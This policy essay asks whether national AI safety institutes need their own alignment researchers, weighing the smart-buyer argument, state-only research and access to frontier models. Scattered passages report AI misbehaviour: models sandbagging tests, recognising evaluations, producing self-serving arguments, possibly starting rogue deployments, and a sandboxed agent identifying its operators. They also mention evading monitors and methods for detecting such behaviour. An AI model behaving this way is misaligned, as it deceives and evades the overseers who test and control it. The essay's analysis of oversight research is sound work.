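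Their evidence is indirect. In data on more than 1,300 business units, research spending responded more strongly to the relevance of basic science, which is harder to absorb, than to that of applied science. That suggests firms do research partly to learn, but it doesn't show that the research made them better judges of others' work. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reports that more than 10,000 works cited the idea in its first 20 years, but it remains a theory about firms, which want to use outside knowledge to make things. An institute often only has to decide whether to believe a claim, which may take less expertise.

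### The intelligent customer in nuclear safety

British nuclear regulation has a rule for almost the same situation, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) sets out for inspectors. The rule applies to companies that hold nuclear site licences, not to the regulator. These companies may pay contractors to do safety work, but they must be "intelligent customers", able to see when work is needed, specify it, supervise it and judge the result. Inspectors may ask how a company wrote the specification and compared the bids, and why it picked the winner. A parliamentary committee could ask an institute the same questions about its grants.

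The rule supports the second step of the argument better than the third. If contractors write a safety case, the licensee must understand its limits, challenge it and be able to lead its presentation to the regulator. But ONR accepts that the licensee may not know enough to do the detailed analysis itself. ONR wants the licensee to have competent, experienced staff, who needn't be active researchers. Alignment, though, has few settled methods of the kind people can learn on a nuclear engineering course, so it is hard to see how anyone would become competent in it without having done some alignment research.

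ONR also lists cases in which decisions about contractors contributed directly to accidents or other trouble: reactor construction at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, the Buncefield oil depot explosion of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Flamanville comes closest to public procurement, since the French state owns the operator, EDF. The smart-buyer argument predicts that a government department that loses its experts will buy badly, and none of the four cases is a clean example of that. They show that organisations still need to oversee the contractors they hire, but they don't show how much expertise that oversight takes.

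### An illustration with 100 proposals

An example with invented numbers illustrates the harm poor judgement might do. Suppose an institute receives 100 research proposals, of which 20 are good. Expert reviewers pass 80 percent of the good proposals and 10 percent of the bad ones. Weaker reviewers pass 60 percent of the good ones and 40 percent of the bad ones.

| Reviewers | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed | Total passed | Share that are good |
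|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 24 | 67% |
| Weaker reviewers | 12 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 44 | 27% |

The weaker reviewers pass three-quarters as many good proposals as the experts do, but four times as many bad ones. If the institute can afford 24 projects and draws them at random from the 44 that the weaker reviewers pass, it will fund six or seven good ones, compared with 16 if it relies on the experts.

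The gap between experts and weaker reviewers depends on how scarce good proposals are. If 50 of the 100 proposals were good, 89 percent of the experts' choices would be good, compared with 60 percent of the weaker reviewers' choices. Expertise is therefore most useful in a field full of plausible ideas that don't work, as alignment may well be.

The weak point is the experts' assumed success rate, since nobody knows how well alignment researchers can predict which research will succeed. Real experts may be quite good at spotting a flawed experiment but not much better than anyone else at judging which research programme will produce useful results in ten years.

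### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 the UK institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI. The institute published the letter the next day at Burnham's request, and he used it to argue for an international agreement. The letter is a useful test of the smart-buyer argument because assessing its claims takes different kinds of expertise.

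*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that by February the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks AI can complete had fallen from eight months to under five. Evaluators can measure this without doing any alignment research. The directors thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, had come much closer because developers increasingly use AI to build their next models. To judge whether they are right, an institute needs to know what happens inside the companies.

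The letter's claim about alignment was that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A well-read official could have written this from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the published warnings of the institute's own alignment team. The letter came months after Geoffrey Irving and several other alignment researchers had left the institute, so either the remaining staff knew enough to make the judgement or it didn't require alignment specialists.

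But the well-read official would have been reading work by active researchers, some of them at the institute. Saying that nobody has reliable evidence is also easier than deciding whether a particular piece of evidence is reliable. If a developer argues in detail next year that a much stronger model is safe, a minister will need an institute that can judge the argument, because always answering "not proven" would be no help and being too easily impressed would be dangerous.

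In the Mythos 5 investigation, the drop in attacks by Anthropic's later models could have been mistaken for a fix if the institute's researchers hadn't checked how often each model suspected it was being tested. Anyone can follow this reasoning now that they have published it, but experience helps with thinking of the check in the first place.

Burnham's next request is harder than the letter. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The first of his four principles is that AI does what people want and that people "can tell when it is going wrong and step in" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A useful standard would have to specify what counts as being able to tell, for models that can recognise a test and whose written reasoning may make an attack look harmless. General reading probably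 isn't enough to work that out.

Irving had a similar job in his first days at the institute in 2024, when officials asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. He cites this in *Reflections on AISI* as an example of technical reasoning feeding into policy, and it shows that governments need such people at short notice. But he had only just arrived, so the knowledge he used came from his years at OpenAI and DeepMind. The episode is a reason to hire someone who has done alignment research, but it supports paying them to continue that research only if their knowledge would otherwise go out of date.

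In this field, an institute probably does need its own alignment experts. An adviser who stopped doing research in 2024 could read about the monitors that developers now run on their own agents, but would never have tried to evade one.

### Borrowing the experts

An institute could instead consult outside experts when it needs them. Even regulators with their own specialists do this. NIRAB's *Advice to Regulators* (2022) records that Britain's nuclear and environment regulators consulted an advisory board on nuclear research during a programme to develop advanced reactors. A panel of outside experts is especially suited to grant decisions, because proposals arrive on a timetable and are seldom secret.

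The panel has to consist of real experts, since a larger panel of weaker reviewers is a poor substitute. With the invented figures above, it would take about 40 weaker reviewers, voting by majority, to pass as few bad proposals as the experts do. That works only if they make their mistakes independently, and people who have read the same few papers probably won't. But experts are scarce, and in a small field many of them work for the developers or want the grants themselves. They also can't set aside their other work when a minister needs an answer by the evening, or see a developer's confidential results without an agreement.

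Secondment, in which another organisation lends the institute a researcher for a year or two, solves the problems of timing and secrecy. ONR allows licensees to count staff on loan from a parent company, as well as contractors who work under the licensee's own training and procedures. However, seconded staff must not be able to go back, singly or as a group, unless the licensee has arranged for someone to take over their work. ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure source of expertise, but it does not guarantee that staff will stay. The UK institute employed its alignment researchers directly, and several left for the same new organisation within months.

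A researcher seconded from a developer would have to judge claims by a past and future employer. Secondees from several companies could also overlook the same things. Irving writes that safety work inside AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of "groupthink", and that when he left DeepMind he underrated independent research for a similar reason. In nuclear construction, ONR treats the firm that designs a plant as an outside resource, never as part of the licensee's core expertise, however long the two work together. An institute would be wise to treat developers' staff the same way.

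Consultants with the right expertise may still not know the institute. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that firms could simply buy absorptive capacity, because newcomers lack the unwritten knowledge of what the organisation needs and how it works. This objection seems weaker for a small institute than for a large manufacturer, because a bright consultant could probably learn enough about the institute in a few months.

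Outside experts could do much of the judging, but the institute still needs a few people of similar standing on staff to choose them, ask the right questions and notice when two of them disagree about something important.

### Experts who favour their own approach

In-house experts have their own bias. Someone who has spent ten years on the debate method may find debate proposals more convincing than equally good proposals on other methods. Cohen and Levinthal expected a similar problem in research groups that share too much of the same specialised knowledge, because the members communicate well with one another but stop taking in outside ideas.

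The illustration with 100 proposals leaves out this problem because it treats all good proposals as equal. The experts' 16 good choices could all take the same approach, and if that approach failed, the whole portfolio would fail. Less expert reviewers with no favourite might at least have spread the money across several approaches.

This bias is a reason to hire from rival schools of thought and use some outside reviewers, more than a reason to have no experts. Experts can also overcome it, as the alignment team did when it published the limits of debate.

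### How small could the team be?

Institutes seldom publish the size of their alignment teams, so any estimate of how many experts they need is rough. Judging outside work takes some knowledge of at least five subjects: tests for misbehaviour, the internal workings of models, monitoring and control, the theory of oversight, and training methods. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) warns licensees about relying on a single person for an essential skill. With two people for each subject, an institute would need about ten experts.

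If they spend half their time on research, they have the equivalent of five full-time staff left for judging and advising. Overseeing 60 grants, about as many as the UK institute has, would occupy between one and two of those staff at five days per grant each year. The rest could assess developers' claims and answer ministers' questions. The team could be smaller if each person covered two subjects, but probably not much smaller than six, the number of people who wrote the Mythos 5 investigation.

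Ten such experts might cost £2.5 million a year, assuming £250,000 each for pay, computing and overheads. That is under 4 percent of the UK institute's budget but roughly a third of the US center's. Countries with less money could rely on the UK institute's judgement, since Burnham has offered its expertise to other governments. They would still want one or two experts of their own who could tell when the British advice didn't suit their needs.

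The team would also not need to invent training methods. Repeating a developer's experiment, attacking a monitor or tracing the cause of an incident would keep its knowledge current without giving the institute a product to defend. The smart-buyer argument doesn't justify a much larger research program, so supporters of one have to show that its results would be worth having in themselves.

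## Is there alignment research that only a state can do?

A team of about ten experts can judge other people's alignment research, so a government that wants a bigger programme needs another reason for it. One possible reason is that only a state can do some of the research. States have legal powers, secrets, money that needn't earn a profit, and some trust from companies that don't trust one another. At least six kinds of research might depend on these advantages.

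| Research | Source of the state's advantage | Can only a state do it? | Is it alignment research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with classified threat information | Secrecy | Yes, for the secret part | Mostly safeguards |
| Comparing rival developers' training records | Trust among rivals, and law | No, but legal powers would help a lot | Yes |
| Holding and selectively sharing risky safety findings | Trust and secrecy | No | Yes |
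| Studies inside defence systems or infrastructure | Control of the site | Yes for defence, often not for infrastructure | Sometimes |
| Ways to verify international agreements | Law | Only trials between governments | No |
| Basic research with no commercial return | Money without a profit motive | No | Often |

### Classified information about weapons

A developer can't fully test whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the law stops the people who know from telling it what to look for. *AI Safety Institutes* pointed out in 2024 that some national-security tests may be open only to government bodies cleared to handle such information.

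In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, began trying to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's models. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of testing, the agency gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It had kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.

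Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations. The agency couldn't reveal more secrets and the company couldn't hand over its users' chats, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented conversations. It caught 94.8 percent of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms. In real use, it flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. Anthropic needed a second step, which examined several flagged conversations together, to recognise these as harmless.

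Nobody outside government could have written that list. But the classifier guards against misuse and doesn't change the model's own tendencies. The expertise also came from a nuclear agency and its laboratories, not from an AI institute.

Alignment researchers might need classified information to find out whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on tests of weapons knowledge. The technique that exposed Cedar, the sandbagging model in the 2025 exercise, was to train a suspected model on one correct answer from the test. If the test is classified, the answer is too, so only staff with security clearance could do the training, in a secure building with a copy of the weights. However, the researchers developed the technique on unclassified tests, and outsiders can keep improving it that way.

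### Training records from rival companies

When the UK institute investigated Mythos 5, it could only guess at the role of training because it lacked the details from Anthropic. Attack rates also varied widely among the Anthropic and OpenAI models it compared. Differences in what each company's training rewarded could explain this, and someone with both companies' training records could check. That would clearly be alignment research, but no institute appears to have published such a comparison.

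Developers can share some things directly with each other. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists the August 2025 findings of a pilot alignment evaluation exercise with OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety issues with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Less than a week later, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying customers.

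Nobody is sure how much cooperation American competition law allows. Developers have called for an exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, describe as a ruse. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether existing law could recognise genuine safety cooperation. Comparing training records is very different from agreeing to slow down, so the legal risk may be small. Still, lawyers might prefer to send the records to a neutral party that keeps them from the company's rivals.

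An organization needn't be a state to get access to AI companies' internal models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told METR how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust.

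METR openly described the compromises it made for this access. A company could leave the pilot without the public finding out, and could redact information about itself. METR left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, but a study of rival companies' training records would consist almost entirely of such comparisons.

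The UK institute would face similar pressure, because it also depends on developers' goodwill. A legal power to demand the records could solve this, so the state's advantage here comes more from law than from trust. Even then the results might disappoint, because a handful of companies train their models in ways that probably differ in hundreds of details, and the records alone couldn't show which detail caused a problem. Researchers could use the records to choose experiments, but somebody would still have to run them.

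### Findings that are risky to publish

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls an alignment finding "dual-use" if it could help reduce large risks but also speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. For example, studying a model's internal workings may reveal deception, but it has also given engineers ideas for models that can handle longer texts. The paper suggests that researchers consider sharing such findings only with people who work on safeguards, and that national AI safety institutes might be well placed to manage the exchange.

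But they expect restricted sharing to be the wrong approach in many cases, because it goes against the norms of open science and makes it harder for others to check a finding or build on it. They add that the accidental boost to capabilities may be small, since so many people are already trying to make models more capable.

No exchange of this kind for alignment findings seems to be public, although governments do share related information. In October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to put more emphasis on sharing what they know about the risks and capabilities of frontier models (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a coordinator in the US government to pass reports of dangerous capabilities to the agencies that can defend against them. That would be useful for a model that is good at hacking,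 but less suited to a secret training method with awkward side effects.

Companies can also share research through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The online essay *On closed-door AI safety research* argues against hoarding safety research but accepts that some dual-use results should stay private, and suggests that the Forum could help. In a later comment, the author conceded that the Forum's sharing agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how anyone would enforce it. A public institute has a modest advantage over an industry body because ministers must answer for it.

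Secrecy would also have weakened some of the UK institute's best work. If it had sent its Mythos 5 investigation only to developers, nobody else could have compared its account with Anthropic's or questioned its reasoning about motive. An institute that restricts a finding should have to explain what harm publication would do, and probably set a date to review the decision.

### Defence systems and infrastructure

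An army that uses an AI agent to manage its supplies will want to know whether the agent follows orders as reliably in service as it did in tests. Researchers can't find out unless the army gives them access. Such a study could be especially informative because a model doing real work is less likely to suspect a test. The state controls access less often in civilian infrastructure, since private companies run many power grids and telephone networks and can invite researchers themselves.

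The closest published example of alignment research that only a state can do is the partnerships between AI companies and the US National Laboratories. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* explains that the policies behind them aim to speed up science. These policies also create opportunities to bring frontier AI into American defence, and they spread sensitive data among more organisations, some with weaker security. The laboratories could be a good place to study alignment in secret, though that isn't the purpose of the partnerships. Defence ministries may also be doing such research without publishing it, so the shortage of public examples is only weak evidence that it is rare.

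### Checking an international agreement

If two rival countries agreed to limit the size of the models they train, each would want to verify the other's compliance without revealing its own weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) surveys several proposed ways to do this, including taps on the network between chips, sealed, tamper-resistant enclosures, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact about a computation without revealing the data in it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technologies are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres can often take their place.

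This checks what people do with their chips. That is important for safety, but it isn't alignment research, because a model that complied with every limit could still be misaligned.

Nonprofits and universities can do most of the design work, and have already done much of it. MIRI, a nonprofit, published a paper in June 2026 on how inspectors might verify restrictions on AI research itself. Some proposals would have governments do more. IFP wants the US center to lead a consortium with industry that would build and test prototypes, and tomsmilton argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain should treat verification as the successor to its institute.

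States become indispensable once countries want to try verification equipment on each other, because a government has to decide whether to let a rival's inspectors into its data centres. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Siddiqui, McGurk and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verification may be a suitable subject for joint research, after considering whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, leak sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm.

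### Research that nobody can sell

Guest and colleagues give three reasons why developers may neglect work that reduces large risks. Competition pushes them to spend on products instead. A new ability is easier to see and measure than a reduced risk. A developer may also collect much of the profit from a model while other people bear most of the damage if it goes wrong.

The third reason implies that alignment research can make everyone except the developer worse off, an effect they call the "dangerous valley". For example, a model might be worth £1 billion if its developer released it, but do £100 billion of damage in a catastrophe, of which the developer would bear £5 billion. With a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, the developer expects to lose £2.5 billion and keeps the model in the laboratory. If alignment research then cuts the risk to 10 percent, the developer's expected loss falls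 to £500 million, so it releases the model, and society faces an expected loss of £10 billion. If the research had cut the risk to 0.5 percent, the expected damage would have been only £500 million and the release would have been worthwhile.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why partial success in alignment could be dangerous when nobody can block a release. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing as one solution. Unlike a charity, a state can both fund the research and block the release of a model that is only partly aligned, though a separate regulator could hold the blocking power.

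Alignment research doesn't need a state. Resolution is continuing work on the theory of debate with philanthropic money, even though the theory has no obvious product. Governments have a stronger case for paying when philanthropists lose interest or all favour the same few ideas. They should also be wary of funding alignment work that mainly makes products more useful, since developers would probably have paid for that anyway.

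### Whose aims would the research serve?

An aligned system does what somebody wants, and that person may want something terrible. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", where the principal is the person or organisation the system acts for. A totalitarian government could use a well-aligned system for mass surveillance, and better alignment would make the system more helpful to that government and less risky for it to use.

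Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to their paper, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take up the same worry about future systems that surpass people at practically all intellectual work. Such a system might take power for itself if it were misaligned, and whoever controlled it might use it to take power if it were aligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a method can in principle reduce one danger without increasing the other, though many current alignment techniques probably make misuse easier. They see more promise in AI control, in making models robust against attack, and in methods that prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine control over a model's behaviour, but they don't recommend giving up on alignment.

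Governments already try to influence what AI models say about politics. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann (2026) recount in *Position* that China has required AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" since 2023. Its internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, the *2025 AI Action Plan* recommends that the government buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". This gives officials a say in what counts as bias, even though the wording sounds neutral. Companies can also shape their models' political answers without a state, and Ball and Hackemann cite Elon Musk's changes to his chatbot Grok.

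China steers its models through regulation, and the American plan works through government contracts. Neither approach needs an alignment institute, so confining an institute to evaluation would do little to stop a government that wanted to control what models say.

Research can still give such a government better tools. The UK institute helped remove dangerous biology from a model's training data, and the same method could keep a model from learning about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann consider data filtering harder to carry out than other ways of shaping a model, but also the most fundamental, because a model can't repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies the information later. Censorship can also spread between countries. Some Western models have given censored answers in Chinese because the public text they were trained on was already censored.

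Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop either. They call for competition between models and better audits of what each one has been aligned to. An institute could help with the audits if it also checked models from its own country. The US center's instructions on political censorship mention only Chinese models.

This gives governments another reason to be careful with the selective sharing that Guest and colleagues suggested. If a national institute held secret methods for controlling a model's behaviour, the public couldn't see whose aims those methods served. Sharing them with institutes in several other democracies would reduce that danger but make the methods less secret.

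### State powers or public money?

Four of the tasks above need powers that only a state has: testing models against classified information, studying them inside military systems, trying out inspections with another government, and requiring rival developers to hand over their training records. Only the last is plainly alignment research, and most institutes don't have the legal authority to do it. It wouldn't need a large laboratory, because a few experienced researchers with that authority and a secure place to work could probably read the records of all the leading developers.

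New training methods, the theory of oversight and most research into why models misbehave need money, computing power and access to good models. A government can supply these, but so can a charity or a company. The case for government funding is that the work is useful and others would do too little of it, but that is not necessarily a reason for the government's own staff to do it.

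## Can an institute get deep enough access to models?

Most alignment research needs a model, and the most capable models belong to a few companies. An institute without legal powers gets whatever access those companies choose to give it. That access is usually enough for testing, but often too little for tracing a behaviour back to its cause in training. Events in 2026 showed that an institute could also lose the access it had.

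### Eight levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from a customer's chat window to a desk beside the engineers. Roughly in order of how much the developer gives up, a researcher might have:

1. The public interface. The researcher sends messages and reads the answers, as any customer can.
2. A version with safeguards removed. A tester can then tell what the model knows from what it is willing to reveal.
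3. The full written reasoning. Many models write out their working before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary.
4. Internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it handles a particular input. The probes in the sandbagging exercise read these.
5. The weights. With a copy, the researcher can run the model on other machines and switch parts of it off.
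6. Permission to fine-tune, which means training the model a little further.
7. Training checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. They can show when a habit first appeared.
8. The developer's own training system, including the data and the reward schemes. The researcher could repeat part of the training with one thing changed.

The order isn't strict. A developer can fine-tune a model on a researcher's data and return only the model's answers, so the researcher changes the weights without seeing them. It can also run the researcher's code on its own machines and send back the activations. Both methods protect the developer's secrets, but they also let it see every experiment, which is awkward if the purpose is to check the developer's own claims.

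No official standard matches access to research. The minimums below are a judgement based mainly on what the UK institute's projects used.

| Kind of work | Least access needed | What deeper access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Public interface; safeguards removed for dangerous subjects | Fine-tuning brings out the model's best performance |
| Tests of behaviour | Public interface | Written reasoning may show that the model suspected a test |
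| Detection of concealed behaviour | Full written reasoning for a first look; fine-tuning to check for sandbagging | Activations give a second, independent signal |
| Explanation of causes | Full written reasoning and control over what the model is told | Checkpoints and the training system can link a behaviour to its origin |
| New training methods | Fine-tuning, on any suitable model | The training system shows whether the method works at full scale |

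An institute is most likely to get stuck on detection. Further training worked best in the sandbagging exercise, but an institute can't use that technique unless it can fine-tune the developer's model.

### What developers have agreed to

AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI. The terms don't appear to be public, so the best evidence of how deep the access goes is the institute's published work. It has tested Claude models before release, attacked the monitors that companies use internally, and measured how often a model's reasoning mentioned a test. This work puts its access at about the third level. It may have had deeper access that it hasn't written about, but it lacked detailed information about Mythos 5's training when it investigated that model.

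Developers can benefit from giving an institute access. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute had found many weaknesses that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release, according to Parallel Parliament. A company has more reason to share a model with people who will find weaknesses in its filters than to hand over training records for a study that may conclude the training was at fault. Voluntary access therefore probably favours research on safeguards over research on alignment.

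The arrangements with Google DeepMind are better documented. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company promises the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum doesn't define the phrase or set a minimum time for testing. It is voluntary, has no legal force and runs for 36 months.

A separate research agreement, announced the same day in December 2025, goes beyond testing. Its text doesn't appear to be public, and the two sides describe it differently. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for Google DeepMind in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, say it covers access to "our proprietary models, data and ideas". AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions shared data and ideas but not models. This may only be a difference in wording. Both accounts list research on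 monitoring a model's written reasoning, which is alignment work and needs no access to weights. Both also promise joint publications, but neither explains what happens if the institute wants to publish something the company doesn't want published.

Getting access through a partnership can create conflicts of interest. Fortune (2025) asked whether the institute could stay objective when testing a partner's models. William Isaac, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, did not answer directly. He said the research was a separate kind of relationship, focused more on future questions than on present models, and that no money would change hands. The lack of payment removes one conflict of interest, but the institute would still have a reason to keep its partner happy.

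Less is known about the Microsoft agreement of May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists its subjects as dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations, but does not cover depth of access, time allowed or the right to publish. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* adds that both the British and the American bodies will help test the company's frontier models. *The New Framework* (McCann, 2026) reports that Google and xAI also agreed to testing in both countries, though AISI's announcement names only Microsoft.

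The US center receives models with weakened or removed protections, which works well for capability tests. According to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, the center's work with Microsoft includes looking for unexpected behaviour. The executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of early access, one of the few public figures on how long access lasts. That is about long enough for the deepest pre-release tests but too short for a serious study of causes. The UK institute, for example, published its investigation of Mythos 5 almost three months after the incident.

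Outsiders can't easily judge how the center uses this access. It has stopped publishing its research, and its staff now report to the White House, according to ABC News.

### How much research needs the deepest access?

When Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the UK institute, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. Most of the research he wanted to do seemed to belong inside a developer, which offered deeper access to frontier models and larger scale. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls this "a bad take". He now thinks only a slice of the research goes most smoothly inside a company, including work that needs full white-box access to the most capable models or full-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. He argues that people inside companies easily come to see this slice as the part that matters.

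The institute's record mostly supports him. Its work on the theory of debate needed mathematicians more than it needed access to models. The flattery study only varied what a user wrote, the filtering study trained its own models from scratch, and the sandbagging exercise used models built for the purpose. Only the Mythos 5 investigation was clearly limited by lack of access.

But researchers choose projects they can do, so a list of finished projects can't show what they would have learned with more access. Irving was also about to start an independent research organisation when he wrote this, and his speciality needs less access than most.

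That organisation, Resolution, takes a more qualified view than "a bad take" might suggest. In its founding announcement, Resolution accepts that people inside the companies, who have close access to frontier models, are best placed to tackle some problems. Joining a company would also have let its founders see how training was going. They stayed outside partly because they may find that alignment is harder than people hope, and they think it is easier to say so loudly from outside.

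The founders also point out that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train frontier models. So even research that starts without access may need it later. A proof about debate requires nothing from a developer, but someone eventually has to use debate in a full-scale training run to find out whether it works there. An institute could do years of useful research before that point, but would then need a developer willing to try the method.

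### What open-weight models can stand in for

With an open-weight model, a researcher can read the activations, change the weights and remove the safeguards without asking anyone. Other scientists can repeat the experiments, and no government can take back a model that an institute has already downloaded. Checkpoints and training data are available only if the developer also publishes them.

These models are also fairly close to the frontier. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Narayan told Parliament that the length of task models can handle had been doubling every five months. At that rate, a gap of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.7 to 2.6 times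 as long as these two can. Many alignment questions don't depend on a difference of that size.

Some problems are more common in more capable models. Mythos 5 produced more self-serving arguments than weaker Claude models did, so someone who studied only weaker models might have seen little of the problem. Models also differ in their training, and in the institute's simulations, attack rates varied widely even among Anthropic's own models. A finding about why DeepSeek's model misbehaves may therefore not apply to Anthropic's, even if the two are equally capable.

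Methods probably carry over from open models to closed ones better than findings about a particular model do. An institute could spend a year developing a way to detect sandbagging on open models, then ask a developer for a week with a closed model to see whether the method still works. The developer would find that much easier to grant than a year with its weights.

### The American restrictions of 2026

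In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to share access to models. Late that year they published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By 2026 the American government was less willing to share and intervened twice.

The first time was the June export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes as an escalation in the American use of such controls. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even those in the United States, and Fortune (2026) reports that this included Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Its wording would also have covered British officials. The order didn't last, and by late July the UK institute was running Mythos 5 in its cyber tests.

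On 7 July the House of Commons science committee warned that Britain could lose access to important technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The committee wanted a realistic plan to build British capabilities in critical areas, so that the country would depend less on its partners.

Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that in September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official told Politico that the government wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Although this was only a request, Anthropic appears to have gone along with it. It had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute,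 and on 22 September it released Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The administration then changed its mind, and by 11 October developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan and lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models the institute could test again. If that is right, the promise of "priority technical access" had not protected the institute from a decision in Washington.

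*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. The institute's October study included results for Mythos 5.1, so the lasting damage to its research seems small. A gap that long does more harm to pre-release testing than to alignment research, because a company may release the model in the meantime, while a three-month alignment study can start two weeks late. A year-long cut-off would be bad for both, although work on open-weight models could continue.

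Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access. They want it to support private testing firms with tools and standards, and to work on ways of verifying what AI systems and agents do. Alignment research on open-weight models would also make the institute less dependent on early access.

### Unreleased models and the price of security

Developers may also keep their strongest models to themselves. Resolution predicts that some will remain unavailable to most people for long periods. In an early example, Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. If the best public models are some way behind the best internal ones, open-weight models are a poorer substitute than the four-to-seven-month gap suggests.

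A model can do harm before its release, because a company may use it to write code or run safety research long before anyone outside has tested it. An institute that sees a model only in the weeks before release would miss this earlier use. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of controls on internal deployment and training among ten gaps in British arrangements.

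Security is another obstacle, because each extra copy of a model's weights gives spies another place to steal them from. Resolution's founders think developers may refuse to share frontier models with independent organisations that haven't invested heavily in security. Even a willing developer may be unable to share a model if someone else also has a say in who gets it.

A developer could have doubts about the UK institute in particular. In April 2026 UK AISI reported on an experiment with an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate the agent. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The July incident followed. In early October the institute described changes to make its test environment more secure and acknowledged that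 work remained.

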